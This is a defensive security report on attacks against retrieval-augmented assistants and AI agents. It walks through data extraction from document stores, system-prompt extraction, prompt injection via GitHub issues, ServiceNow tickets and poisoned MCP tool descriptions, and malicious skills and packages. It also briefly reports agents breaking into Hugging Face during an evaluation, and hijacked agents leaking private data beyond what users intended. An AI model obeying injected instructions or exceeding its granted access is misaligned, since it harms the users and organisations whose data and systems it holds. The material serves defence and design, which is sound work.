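Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tried to extract stored text with two-part questions. One part steered the search towards a subject, and the other told the model to repeat what it had been given. They used a collection of 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another of 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, and retrieved two items per question. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, up to half of the 250 questions produced text that closely matched a stored item.

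That rate is the share of questions that worked, not the share of the store that leaked. On the Enron emails, the 250 questions retrieved 452 different items, and the model's output included 208 close matches. Even if each match came from a different email, that is about 0.04% of the collection. But someone looking for particular details needs far less than the whole collection. In a separate test aimed at personal details, 250 questions to the same model produced 205 items such as phone numbers and email addresses.

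Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked commercial systems in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*. OpenAI lets customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and upload documents to them. Qi and colleagues extracted stored text from all 25 GPTs they chose at random, using at most two questions for each. They then tried to copy as much as possible from two known collections, using questions that the GPTs generated.

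| Test | Stored material | Questions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 500,000 emails | 250 | At most 0.04% of emails, as close matches |
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200,000 medical conversations | 250 | At most 0.06% of conversations, as close matches |
| Qi and colleagues, custom GPT | A book of 77,000 words | 100 | 41% of the text, word for word |
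| Qi and colleagues, custom GPT | Wikipedia articles, 1,569,000 words | 100 | 3% of the text, word for word |

The last two results amount to roughly 32,000 and 47,000 words, or a few hundred words per question. The shares recovered differ much more, mainly because the stores differ in size. At the same rate, copying all of the Wikipedia articles would take more than 3,300 questions, and probably many more, because later questions would keep retrieving text the attacker already had. A limit on questions per user therefore protects a large store much better than a small one, but does little to protect a single sensitive record.

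Qi and colleagues also tested ten open models and found that larger ones generally copied more accurately. Training a model to follow instructions made it far more likely to repeat its context. Models leaked more text when the chunks were longer or ended at a full sentence. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current products, whose makers have had two years to train against such requests.

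Attackers have also improved. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2026, describe IKEA, which extracts knowledge without openly telling the model to ignore its rules, and RAGCRAWLER, which uses relationships between documents to choose the next question. A filter that looks for requests to repeat the context would probably miss a long series of normal-looking questions. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as recovering as much of the wanted material as possible, with little irrelevant text and without being detected. There is still no common scale for comparing these attacks. Xu and colleagues point out that some studies count exact copies while others count personal details. Bodea and colleagues found very few tests on live systems.

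A permission filter limits all of these attacks to documents the user may read anyway. A public assistant has no such limit if it draws on the same private records for every visitor. Its owner should assume that a patient visitor can read anything in the store, and should keep out any data that would cause harm if made public.

### Finding out whether a document is in the store

An attacker without access to the vectors can still infer from the assistant's answers whether the store contains a known document. This is membership inference against the document store. If the store holds an addiction clinic's records, confirming that a person has a record there reveals that he was a patient. A manager might also test whether someone has filed a particular complaint against him.

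Xu and colleagues describe one method, S²MIA, that compares the document with the system's output, since a close resemblance suggests that the search found the document. Another, called IA, uses questions whose answers depend on whether the document is present. The manager could ask about a detail that appears only in the complaint and check whether the assistant answers correctly.

Filtering by permission should keep attackers from retrieving documents they are not allowed to read. Post-filtering, which removes restricted chunks after ranking, can still reveal that such documents exist if the application shows how many results it removed. For example, if a question about a complaint returns two sources instead of the usual five, this suggests that restricted chunks closely match the question. Pre-filtering prevents this leak because restricted chunks never enter the ranking.

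Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee for systems in which users share records they may not read directly. The system adds randomness so that no single document can change the answers much. For any two stores that differ in one document, and any possible answer a, it requires

Pr(a with the document) ≤ e^ε × Pr(a without the document)

and the same with the two stores swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stricter. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the document is present or absent. After seeing one answer, he can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure that it is present. This comes to 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1.

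Each answer weakens the protection. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up, so 20 answers at 0.1 each give a total of 2, and the attacker's certainty can reach 88%. The system then has to stop answering, add more randomness or accept weaker protection.

Differential privacy also makes the system less useful. Suppose only one page gives the address for restoring VPN access, and without that page the model would guess the right address 1% of the time. With ε = 1, adding the page can raise this to at most 2.7%. A helpdesk needs to repeat facts found in a single document, and the guarantee prevents this. Differential privacy makes more sense where many records support the same answer, such as the usual side effects of a common drug.

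A developer can avoid further privacy loss with each question by generating an artificial collection once and searching that instead. Xu and colleagues list DP-SynRAG as a method of this kind. Its privacy loss is fixed when the developer creates the collection, so later questions add nothing, but rare facts are still likely to disappear. Other methods add the randomness to individual words, to the search or to the model's output. Their running costs are poorly documented. Bodea and colleagues found five papers that proposed differential privacy for stored documents. Three had implemented their proposals, and none of the five considered the cost or the delay.

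### Hidden instructions and tool descriptions

The context also holds text that the developer never meant users to read, and a user may be able to extract it by asking the model to repeat it. Qi and colleagues easily extracted the system prompts, which are the developers' standing instructions, from all the GPTs they tested. The prompts helped them tell the GPTs how to search the uploaded files. Tool names, descriptions and parameter schemas are often in the same context, so a developer should expect users to obtain them too, although Qi and colleagues did not measure this separately.

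For the helpdesk, a leaked schema might reveal that the assistant can close tickets and that the ticket tool accepts an employee number. Someone who reads the schema gains no new permissions but can learn from it what to try. The leak does much more damage if the developer put a password or a customer's details in the prompt. Passwords belong in the code that runs the tools, where the model never reads them. An instruction in the prompt such as "show personnel files only to managers" shouldn't be the only protection, because the files are already in the context when the model applies it.

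### Vector databases without a lock

The assistant's access checks don't protect a database that people can connect to directly without logging in. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), early releases of several vector databases had no authentication, so anyone who could connect could read the contents. A developer might start such a database on a laptop, where only she can reach it, and later move it to a cloud server with the same settings. If the server accepts connections from the internet, a stranger can download the chunks, or reconstruct much of the text from the vectors if the chunks are stored elsewhere. If the database also accepts changes, the stranger can add false documents.

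Requiring passwords and keeping the database on a private network fixes the most obvious weakness, but the assistant's own account is still a risk. In many designs that account can read every chunk, and the application applies the user's permissions afterwards, so anyone who steals the account's password can read the whole database. The company can limit the damage by keeping personnel files in a separate database with a separate account, and by giving the assistant read-only access. Backups need the same protection as the live database, and an access log should show when someone starts downloading thousands of chunks.

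## Agents that act with borrowed permissions

Privilege escalation means gaining the ability to do something that one's own permissions don't allow. Usually, an intruder exploits a bug to get an administrator's account. An attacker who can steer an agent can have it use its own account for him, so he may not need to steal a password or take over an account.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the billing records. A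 user who had no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the records.

Hardy argues that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden files would have needed updating every time Tymshare created a sensitive one.

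The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the user but had no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file instead of the file's name. He couldn't give it a capability for the billing records because he didn't have one.

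The helpdesk assistant is in the same position as the compiler if it looks up tickets through an account that can open all of them. Suppose an employee asks for ticket 4127, a colleague's complaint that the employee isn't allowed to read. The ticket system returns the complaint because the request comes from the assistant's account, which has permission to open it.

The assistant is harder to repair than the compiler because text in the context can affect which tool the model calls and every argument it supplies, whereas Tymshare's user controlled one file name. The model can't reliably track whose authority applies, but the code around it can, because it has the identity of the logged-in user. That code could give the model a list of the employee's own tickets to choose from and reject any other number. Like a capability, an entry on that list would both identify a ticket and show that she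 may open it.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise her three open tickets. One began as an email from an outsider, who automatically receives every update to the ticket. His email contains a hidden instruction to copy other tickets into this one.

With a shared service account, the application logs in to the ticket system under the same name for every employee. The ticket system can't distinguish one employee's requests from another's, so it allows anything the account may do. At worst, the hidden instruction could make the assistant send the outsider any ticket in the company, or delete every ticket if the account has that right. The ticket system's log would show only the assistant's name.

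The company could instead have the assistant use an access token delegated by the employee. An access token is a string that a program sends with its requests in place of a password. Under OAuth, a common standard for delegation, the employee logs in to an authorization server and approves the assistant's access, and the server issues a token that lets the assistant act for her. The token carries scopes, which are labels such as "read tickets" that limit its use. The ticket system now applies her permissions, so the assistant's request for ticket 4127 fails. But the hidden instruction can still lead the assistant to do anything that both her permissions and the scopes allow. At worst, the assistant sends the outsider every ticket she may read. If an IT administrator makes the same request, that could be every ticket in the company.

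Delegation also requires a user to grant the permissions. When a stranger's email triggers the agent, no employee has logged in, so the company may be tempted to fall back on the shared account.

The narrowest option is to give the assistant an identity of its own and a new token for each task. For this request, the token could name both the assistant and the employee, allow the assistant to read her three open tickets, and expire after ten minutes. The permitted actions are

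P = U ∩ A ∩ T

where U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the company allows the agent to take, and T is the set the task requires. An action must be in all three. The assistant can't open a fourth ticket or write to any of them. The worst the outsider can do through the ticket system is to distort the summary, perhaps by adding a false instruction about passwords.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the system holds 20,000 tickets, the employee may read 15 of them, and the delegated token allows both reading and writing.

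| Authority | Tickets exposed when an employee asks | Tickets exposed when an administrator asks | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 20,000 | 20,000 | Leak or alter any ticket |
| User's delegated token | 15 | 20,000 | Leak or alter whatever the user can |
| Agent identity with a task token | 3 | 3 | Give a false summary of the three tickets |

The task token protects the administrator's request only if something other than the model decides what the task requires, because a model that has read the hidden instruction might ask for more tickets. The code should therefore fix the token's limits from the user's request, before any outside text enters the context. This works well for "summarise my open tickets" but badly for "find out why so many people lost VPN access this week", which may need hundreds of tickets from across the company. Someone also has to write and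 maintain the rules for each kind of task, while a shared account takes a few minutes to set up.

### Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls the underlying weakness "excessive agency". Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damaging actions, which covers errors as well as attacks. Agents also exceeded their authority in 2026 without an outside attacker, most visibly in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, as METR reported.

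OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. The developer chose a plugin that can also send messages. A hostile email causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Three design faults contribute to this, and correcting any one of them would help.

Excessive functionality means the agent has tools its job doesn't require. For an agent that only needs to read mail, the remedy is a plugin that can't send it. OWASP also warns about plugins that developers tried out and forgot to remove, and about open-ended tools. If an agent needs to write a file, a tool that only writes files is much safer than one that runs any command on the computer.

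A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. For example, a tool meant only to read a database might connect through an account that can also change and delete records. For the mail assistant, OWASP recommends a token with a read-only scope. This protects the mailbox even after the plugin's sending function has been removed, because a bug in the plugin could let an unexpected command through, and the mail server would reject it.

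An agent has excessive autonomy when it carries out high-impact actions without anyone checking them. The mail assistant could instead prepare a draft and let the user press "send". Users may approve drafts without reading them, so this works better as a supplement to the other two changes than as a substitute.

The helpdesk needs to send some mail, so it can't copy the read-only design exactly. It could use a tool that sends only ticket confirmations, from an account that can't write to outside addresses, and require an IT employee to approve password resets. OWASP advises enforcing permissions in the ticket and mail systems, where the checks apply to every request, rather than relying on the model. It also recommends logging actions and limiting their rate, but only to reduce the damage, though a rate limit wouldn't stop a single email from leaking the administrator's password.

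### What MCP requires of tokens

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its authorization rules determine much of how delegated tokens are handled. The July 2026 revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a developer can publish a server that accepts calls from anyone. Servers that communicate over the web and use authorization should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. Servers that exchange data directly with a program on the same computer should take their credentials from that computer's settings.

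For the helpdesk's ticket server, the process would work like this:

1. The assistant calls the ticket server without a token. The server refuses and tells it where to find the authorization server and, ideally, which scopes to request.
2. The assistant opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the ticket server as the intended recipient of the token.
3. The employee logs in and approves the access. The assistant receives a one-time code, which it exchanges for a token. It also supplies a secret proving that it started the process, so a thief can't use the code alone.
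4. The assistant includes the token in every request, and the ticket server checks each time that the token is valid and meant for it.

The last check, called audience validation, matters because a token works for whoever holds it. Suppose the employee also connects the assistant to a canteen plugin that an outside supplier runs, and the plugin uses the same authorization server. The supplier receives a genuine token issued in her name. If the ticket server accepted any genuine token from that authorization server, the supplier, or an intruder on its server, could use this one to request her tickets. Audience validation makes the ticket server reject the plugin's token.

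Assistants must name the intended recipient in every token request, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this ties the token to that recipient only if the authorization server supports the feature. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, says the July revision turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into "non-negotiable requirements". But the rule about naming the recipient predates that revision. WorkOS dates it to June 2025 and says developers still widely omit both the recipient's name and the audience check.

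The ticket server may have to call another system, such as a database at the ticket software's supplier. The specification forbids it to forward the assistant's token, a practice called token passthrough, and requires it to use a separate token from the other system's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The database might treat a forwarded token as already checked by the ticket server when it had not been. An assistant whose token worked in both places could bypass the ticket server's checks and limits by calling the database directly. The database's log might show the request as coming from the wrong program, which would make an attack harder to investigate. A thief with a stolen token could also take data through a server that forwards tokens without checking them.

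The same guidance describes how an MCP server can become a confused deputy when it connects many assistants to an outside service under one fixed identity. An employee approves the connection once, and the service stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again. An attacker then registers his own program with the MCP server and sends her a link. If she clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker's program gains access in her name. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask her to approve each program by name before it sends her to the outside service.

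MCP also encourages narrow scopes, but a long task can widen them. If a call needs more permission than the token grants, the server should list the missing scopes, and the assistant can ask the user for a new token. Under the specification, the assistant should request its earlier scopes again along with the new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation says this supports long tasks that need extra privileges as new information arrives. The agent doesn't lose access halfway through, but its permissions tend to accumulate. An agent that needed to write one file in the morning may still be able to write files in the afternoon, when it reads a hostile web page. To avoid this, the developer has to end the task or request a token with fewer scopes.

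These rules determine whether a program may use a token, but not whether the employee wanted a particular call. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), which discusses the release candidate for the July revision, says that agent identity, authorization of each request, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. A hijacked agent can therefore present a valid token to the right server and still do what the attacker wants.

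### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They keep each project's files in a repository, which may be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue".

Invariant Labs, a security company, set up a demonstration GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. It connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's own MCP server, then opened an issue containing hostile instructions in the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the instructions, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move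 to South America.

As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent had access to the private repositories because it worked through the user's account. The attacker, who had no right to read them, exploited this weakness of the delegated token. Audience validation would not have helped, since the agent was using the right credentials with the right server.

Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub MCP server, but also says that the server's code isn't at fault and that GitHub alone can't fix the problem by patching the server. Heise online also reports that the attack doesn't exploit a bug in the server. The word "vulnerability" may lead a company to wait for a patch and leave its agents' permissions unchanged.

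For this request, the agent needed access only to the public repository. A token limited to that repository would have left the agent with no private data to publish. Invariant Labs, which sells software for controlling agents, also suggests a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have prevented this leak, but it would also prevent an agent from updating two related projects together. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, though Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

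The demonstration showed that the attack was possible in May 2025 with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Invariant Labs reports no success rate, so the demonstration does not show how often the attack would have worked then or would work with current models.

### One agent enlisting another

Giving an agent only harmless tools doesn't limit it if it can ask a more capable agent for help. The security company AppOmni showed this in November 2025 with Now Assist, a product from ServiceNow, whose platform companies use to manage IT tickets. Now Assist lets customers run several AI agents that can find each other and share work.

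Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of security research at the time, tested an agent that could read and summarise incident tickets alongside one that could read, create and update records. The attack had four steps:

1. A user with few privileges created a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy in the contents of another ticket, which this user couldn't open, and to find another agent if it needed help.
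2. An administrator started a task that made the summarising agent read the ticket.
3. The summarising agent couldn't update records, so the system enlisted the agent that could, and that agent copied the restricted text.
4. The attacker opened his own ticket and read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give an attacker's account the administrator role, so the attacker no longer needed to borrow anyone's permissions.

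Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of the person who starts the task. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, but both agents were acting for the administrator who started the task, and they differed in their tools. Limiting the summarising agent to reading achieved little because it could ask the other agent to use its tools. A company that checks an agent for excessive functionality therefore has to count the tools of every other agent that the agent can enlist.

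ServiceNow told Costello that these behaviours were intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". According to AppOmni, Now Assist by default put agents deployed to the same chat channel on the same team and made them discoverable to each other, often without the customer realising it. Defaults are mainly the supplier's choice, and a customer who never opened the relevant settings would have had this risky arrangement.

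The attack required tools that ran without approval. AppOmni recommends human supervision for tools that change records or send email, and separate teams for agents with different duties. It also sells a product that monitors agents, but neither recommendation requires it. Separate teams limit the damage from a hijacking but don't prevent it, because instructions in a hostile ticket can still trigger any tool available to the team that reads it.

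A stricter rule, based on task tokens, would let an agent that asks for help pass on only the permissions it already has for the task. Summarising a ticket requires reading it, so the record-updating agent would have received only the right to read that ticket, even though an administrator had started the task and the agent's own tools could change records.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began consulting on how companies should identify agents and control their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. Comments were due by 2 April (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*), and NIST received more than 600, according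 to Biometric Update (*NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*).

Two blog posts followed. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need the same identity foundation as people and existing software. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved in riskier decisions. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

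These principles favour the agent identity with a task token over the shared account. NIST also wants to keep an agent's permissions separate from its choice of actions, so that a hijacked model can't enlarge its own permissions. To stop a confused deputy, NIST combines this separation with delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the project as potential. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, but has not yet produced a draft project description. Biometric Update expects demonstrations for businesses and consumers,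 followed by a detailed practice guide.

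## Malicious and compromised plugins

A company that issues a narrow token for each task still has to give that token to a plugin, which someone else may have written. An attacker can target the plugin's code, which runs on the company's computers or the supplier's server, or its tool descriptions, which the model reads. The attacker can also steal the credentials the plugin uses to log in to other systems.

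If the helpdesk installs an outside supplier's email plugin, malicious code in the plugin could copy every message it sends, and a malicious description could lead the model to fill in the wrong address. An attacker who stole the plugin's credentials could log in to the mail service without going through the assistant.

### Descriptions that affect other tools

Useful tool descriptions often mention other tools. The ticket tool's description might instruct the model to look up the employee's number in the staff directory before creating a ticket, and the tool works only if the model does so. A canteen plugin's description could similarly instruct the model to send all email through a certain address, because the format doesn't limit a description to its own tool. MCP's design isolates servers from one another, but their descriptions still appear in the same context.

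Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) and demonstrated it on Cursor, a coding assistant. In the first experiment, a tool that claimed to add two numbers had hidden instructions in its description. Cursor read the user's private keys and a configuration file that often contains other servers' credentials, then passed them to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor did ask the user to approve the call, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the full argument.

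In the second experiment, Cursor was connected to a legitimate email server and a malicious one. The malicious server's description made Cursor send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user never had to use the malicious tool. Invariant Labs gave no success rates, so these experiments show only that the attack was possible.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often poisoned tool descriptions work. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models, and tested 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off. Each model saw one server's genuine tools and one poisoned description, followed by a harmless request. An attack counted as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to carry it out. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded, with rates from 5.1% to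 72.8% depending on the model and setting.

| What the poisoned description does | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Changes a detail of a call the user wants, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| Adds a harmful call when the user asks for what the poisoned tool offers | 36.7% |
| Adds a harmful call when the user asks for something else | 26.7% |

The first type is also the hardest to notice, because the user asked for an email and the assistant does send one. No model refused more than 3% of the attacks. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues did not count as a success because the attack would be less stealthy. That outcome might still suit a real attacker, because it runs the attacker's code.

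Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%. The effect of size is less clear, since with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test recorded the calls they proposed without any check by an application or a user. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how a current, well-built assistant would behave.

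Wang and colleagues took attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark for instructions hidden in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. On one model the success rate was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The researchers suggest that a description needs to tell the model when to act, while a tool result gets attention because it is the newest text in the context. A company that tests descriptions with ordinary injection attacks could wrongly conclude that its assistant is safe.

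### Changes after approval

The owner of an MCP server can change its tool descriptions at any time. The IT department might approve the canteen plugin in March, when its description covers only menus. If in June the owner adds a sentence about email, the assistant reads that sentence the next time it fetches the tool list. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". The employee might see nothing odd, because the assistant's visible log would list only calls to the trusted email tool.

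Agent skills have the same weakness. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that after the skill passed review, AIR replaced the content at that address without having to change the skill file. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The claim that it reached 26,000 agents comes from AIR itself, which sells security products.

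Criminals use skills too. In the same month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, contained malicious skills, two of which installed malware that steals data from Macs. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered research by Zenity Labs into attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but this isn't a count of victims because some people may have downloaded a version from before the code was added.

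The TrojanPony campaign, which began in July at the latest, offered "enhanced" copies of popular skills that still did their original job while stealing passwords from Windows computers. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on AIR's findings, reports 487 affected code repositories and apps by 26 November. Of these, 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills and 20 were repositories the attackers had taken over from honest developers. One of the malicious skills was still listed in a public directory, where three separate scans had marked it as safe.

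Ox Security looked at 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 26% of the skills Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code on installation. Of the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation. These figures suggest that a scanner that checks only for malicious code will miss many malicious plugins. They cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common malicious plugins are overall.

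### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. In September 2025 a developer unconnected with Postmark copied the code of its official MCP server and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of software packages. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer's own address.

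Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but the Postmark-MCP package apparently had a much shorter record. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Users who see the fifteen clean versions before it but don't check the dates can mistake them for a long history.

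Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed kept running. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and that its service was unaffected.

Koi estimates that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It guesses that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. None of these accounts names a victim, so the actual harm is unknown.

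The plugin added the extra address after the model had written its tool call, so a more resistant model would not have prevented it. The tool call was for sending an email, and the model received accurate confirmation that the email had been sent.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a widely used library that connects applications to different suppliers' models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Unlike postmark-mcp, the compromised package was the genuine project.

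*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack on LiteLLM to Trivy, a security scanner that ran during every release build. The build process did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran a compromised copy. All the build steps shared one environment, where the scanner could read the long-lived credentials for publishing packages. The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

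FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company found malware in LiteLLM that collected private keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. An engineer was running an MCP plugin in Cursor, and the plugin pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Someone could have vetted the plugin's own code thoroughly and still installed the malware with it.

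The accounts disagree on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the shortest time, followed by FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Account | Time available | Downloads of the bad versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

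PyPI runs the registry and carried out the removal, so its figures are probably the most reliable. Both counts overstate the number of victims, because automated builds download packages repeatedly. One of the two versions ran its malware whenever Python started, even during installation, while the other ran it only when the application loaded a particular part of LiteLLM.

Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) calls this the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, but it gave no source for that number. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, which Mercor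 had not confirmed.

### Stolen tokens in the Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift connect to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

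From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used these tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The stolen data could lead to further break-ins, because support records sometimes contain passwords. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) says the attackers looked for access keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Wiz adds that on 9 August they opened a few Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift.

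The attackers presented Salesforce with valid tokens for an application its customers had approved. They did not need to deceive a model or even message the chatbot, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce. The tokens were meant for Salesforce, so checking their intended recipient would not have helped.

Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift, which would cancel the old tokens. Salesloft didn't say in the notice that anyone had stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned the public on 26 August, after the attackers had had at least ten days to copy data.

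### What each control catches

The table compares the main controls by how each attack worked. Events have confirmed only some of the entries, such as the protection that fixed versions gave LiteLLM's users.

| Control | Description changed later | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Only for plugins run locally | Yes, if fixed before 1.0.16 | Yes | No |
| Signatures | No | Only if someone checks the signer | Yes, if the release had to come from the normal process | No |
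| Approved list | No | Yes, if checked with Postmark | No | No |
| Renewed approval of descriptions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Isolation | Partly | No | Largely | No |
| Fast token revocation | No | No | Limits use of stolen credentials | Limits the theft |

Fixing each component to a specific version is the defence with the best evidence. LiteLLM says users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were not affected because the image specifies the version of each component. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that use LiteLLM directly would have accepted a malicious version. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version and a fingerprint, called a hash, of every component, including those the company did not choose.

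Developers still have to install new versions eventually, if only to fix security flaws. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", such as refusing any version less than three days old, with exceptions for urgent fixes. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM, which PyPI removed within hours. It might not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the package's entry in a public malware database, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after the malicious release.

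Pinning a plugin to a fixed version doesn't help much when it runs on the supplier's server, because the supplier can change the code without the customer installing anything. Ox Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publisher. It also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so only a review before installation could catch those, not version pinning or renewed approval.

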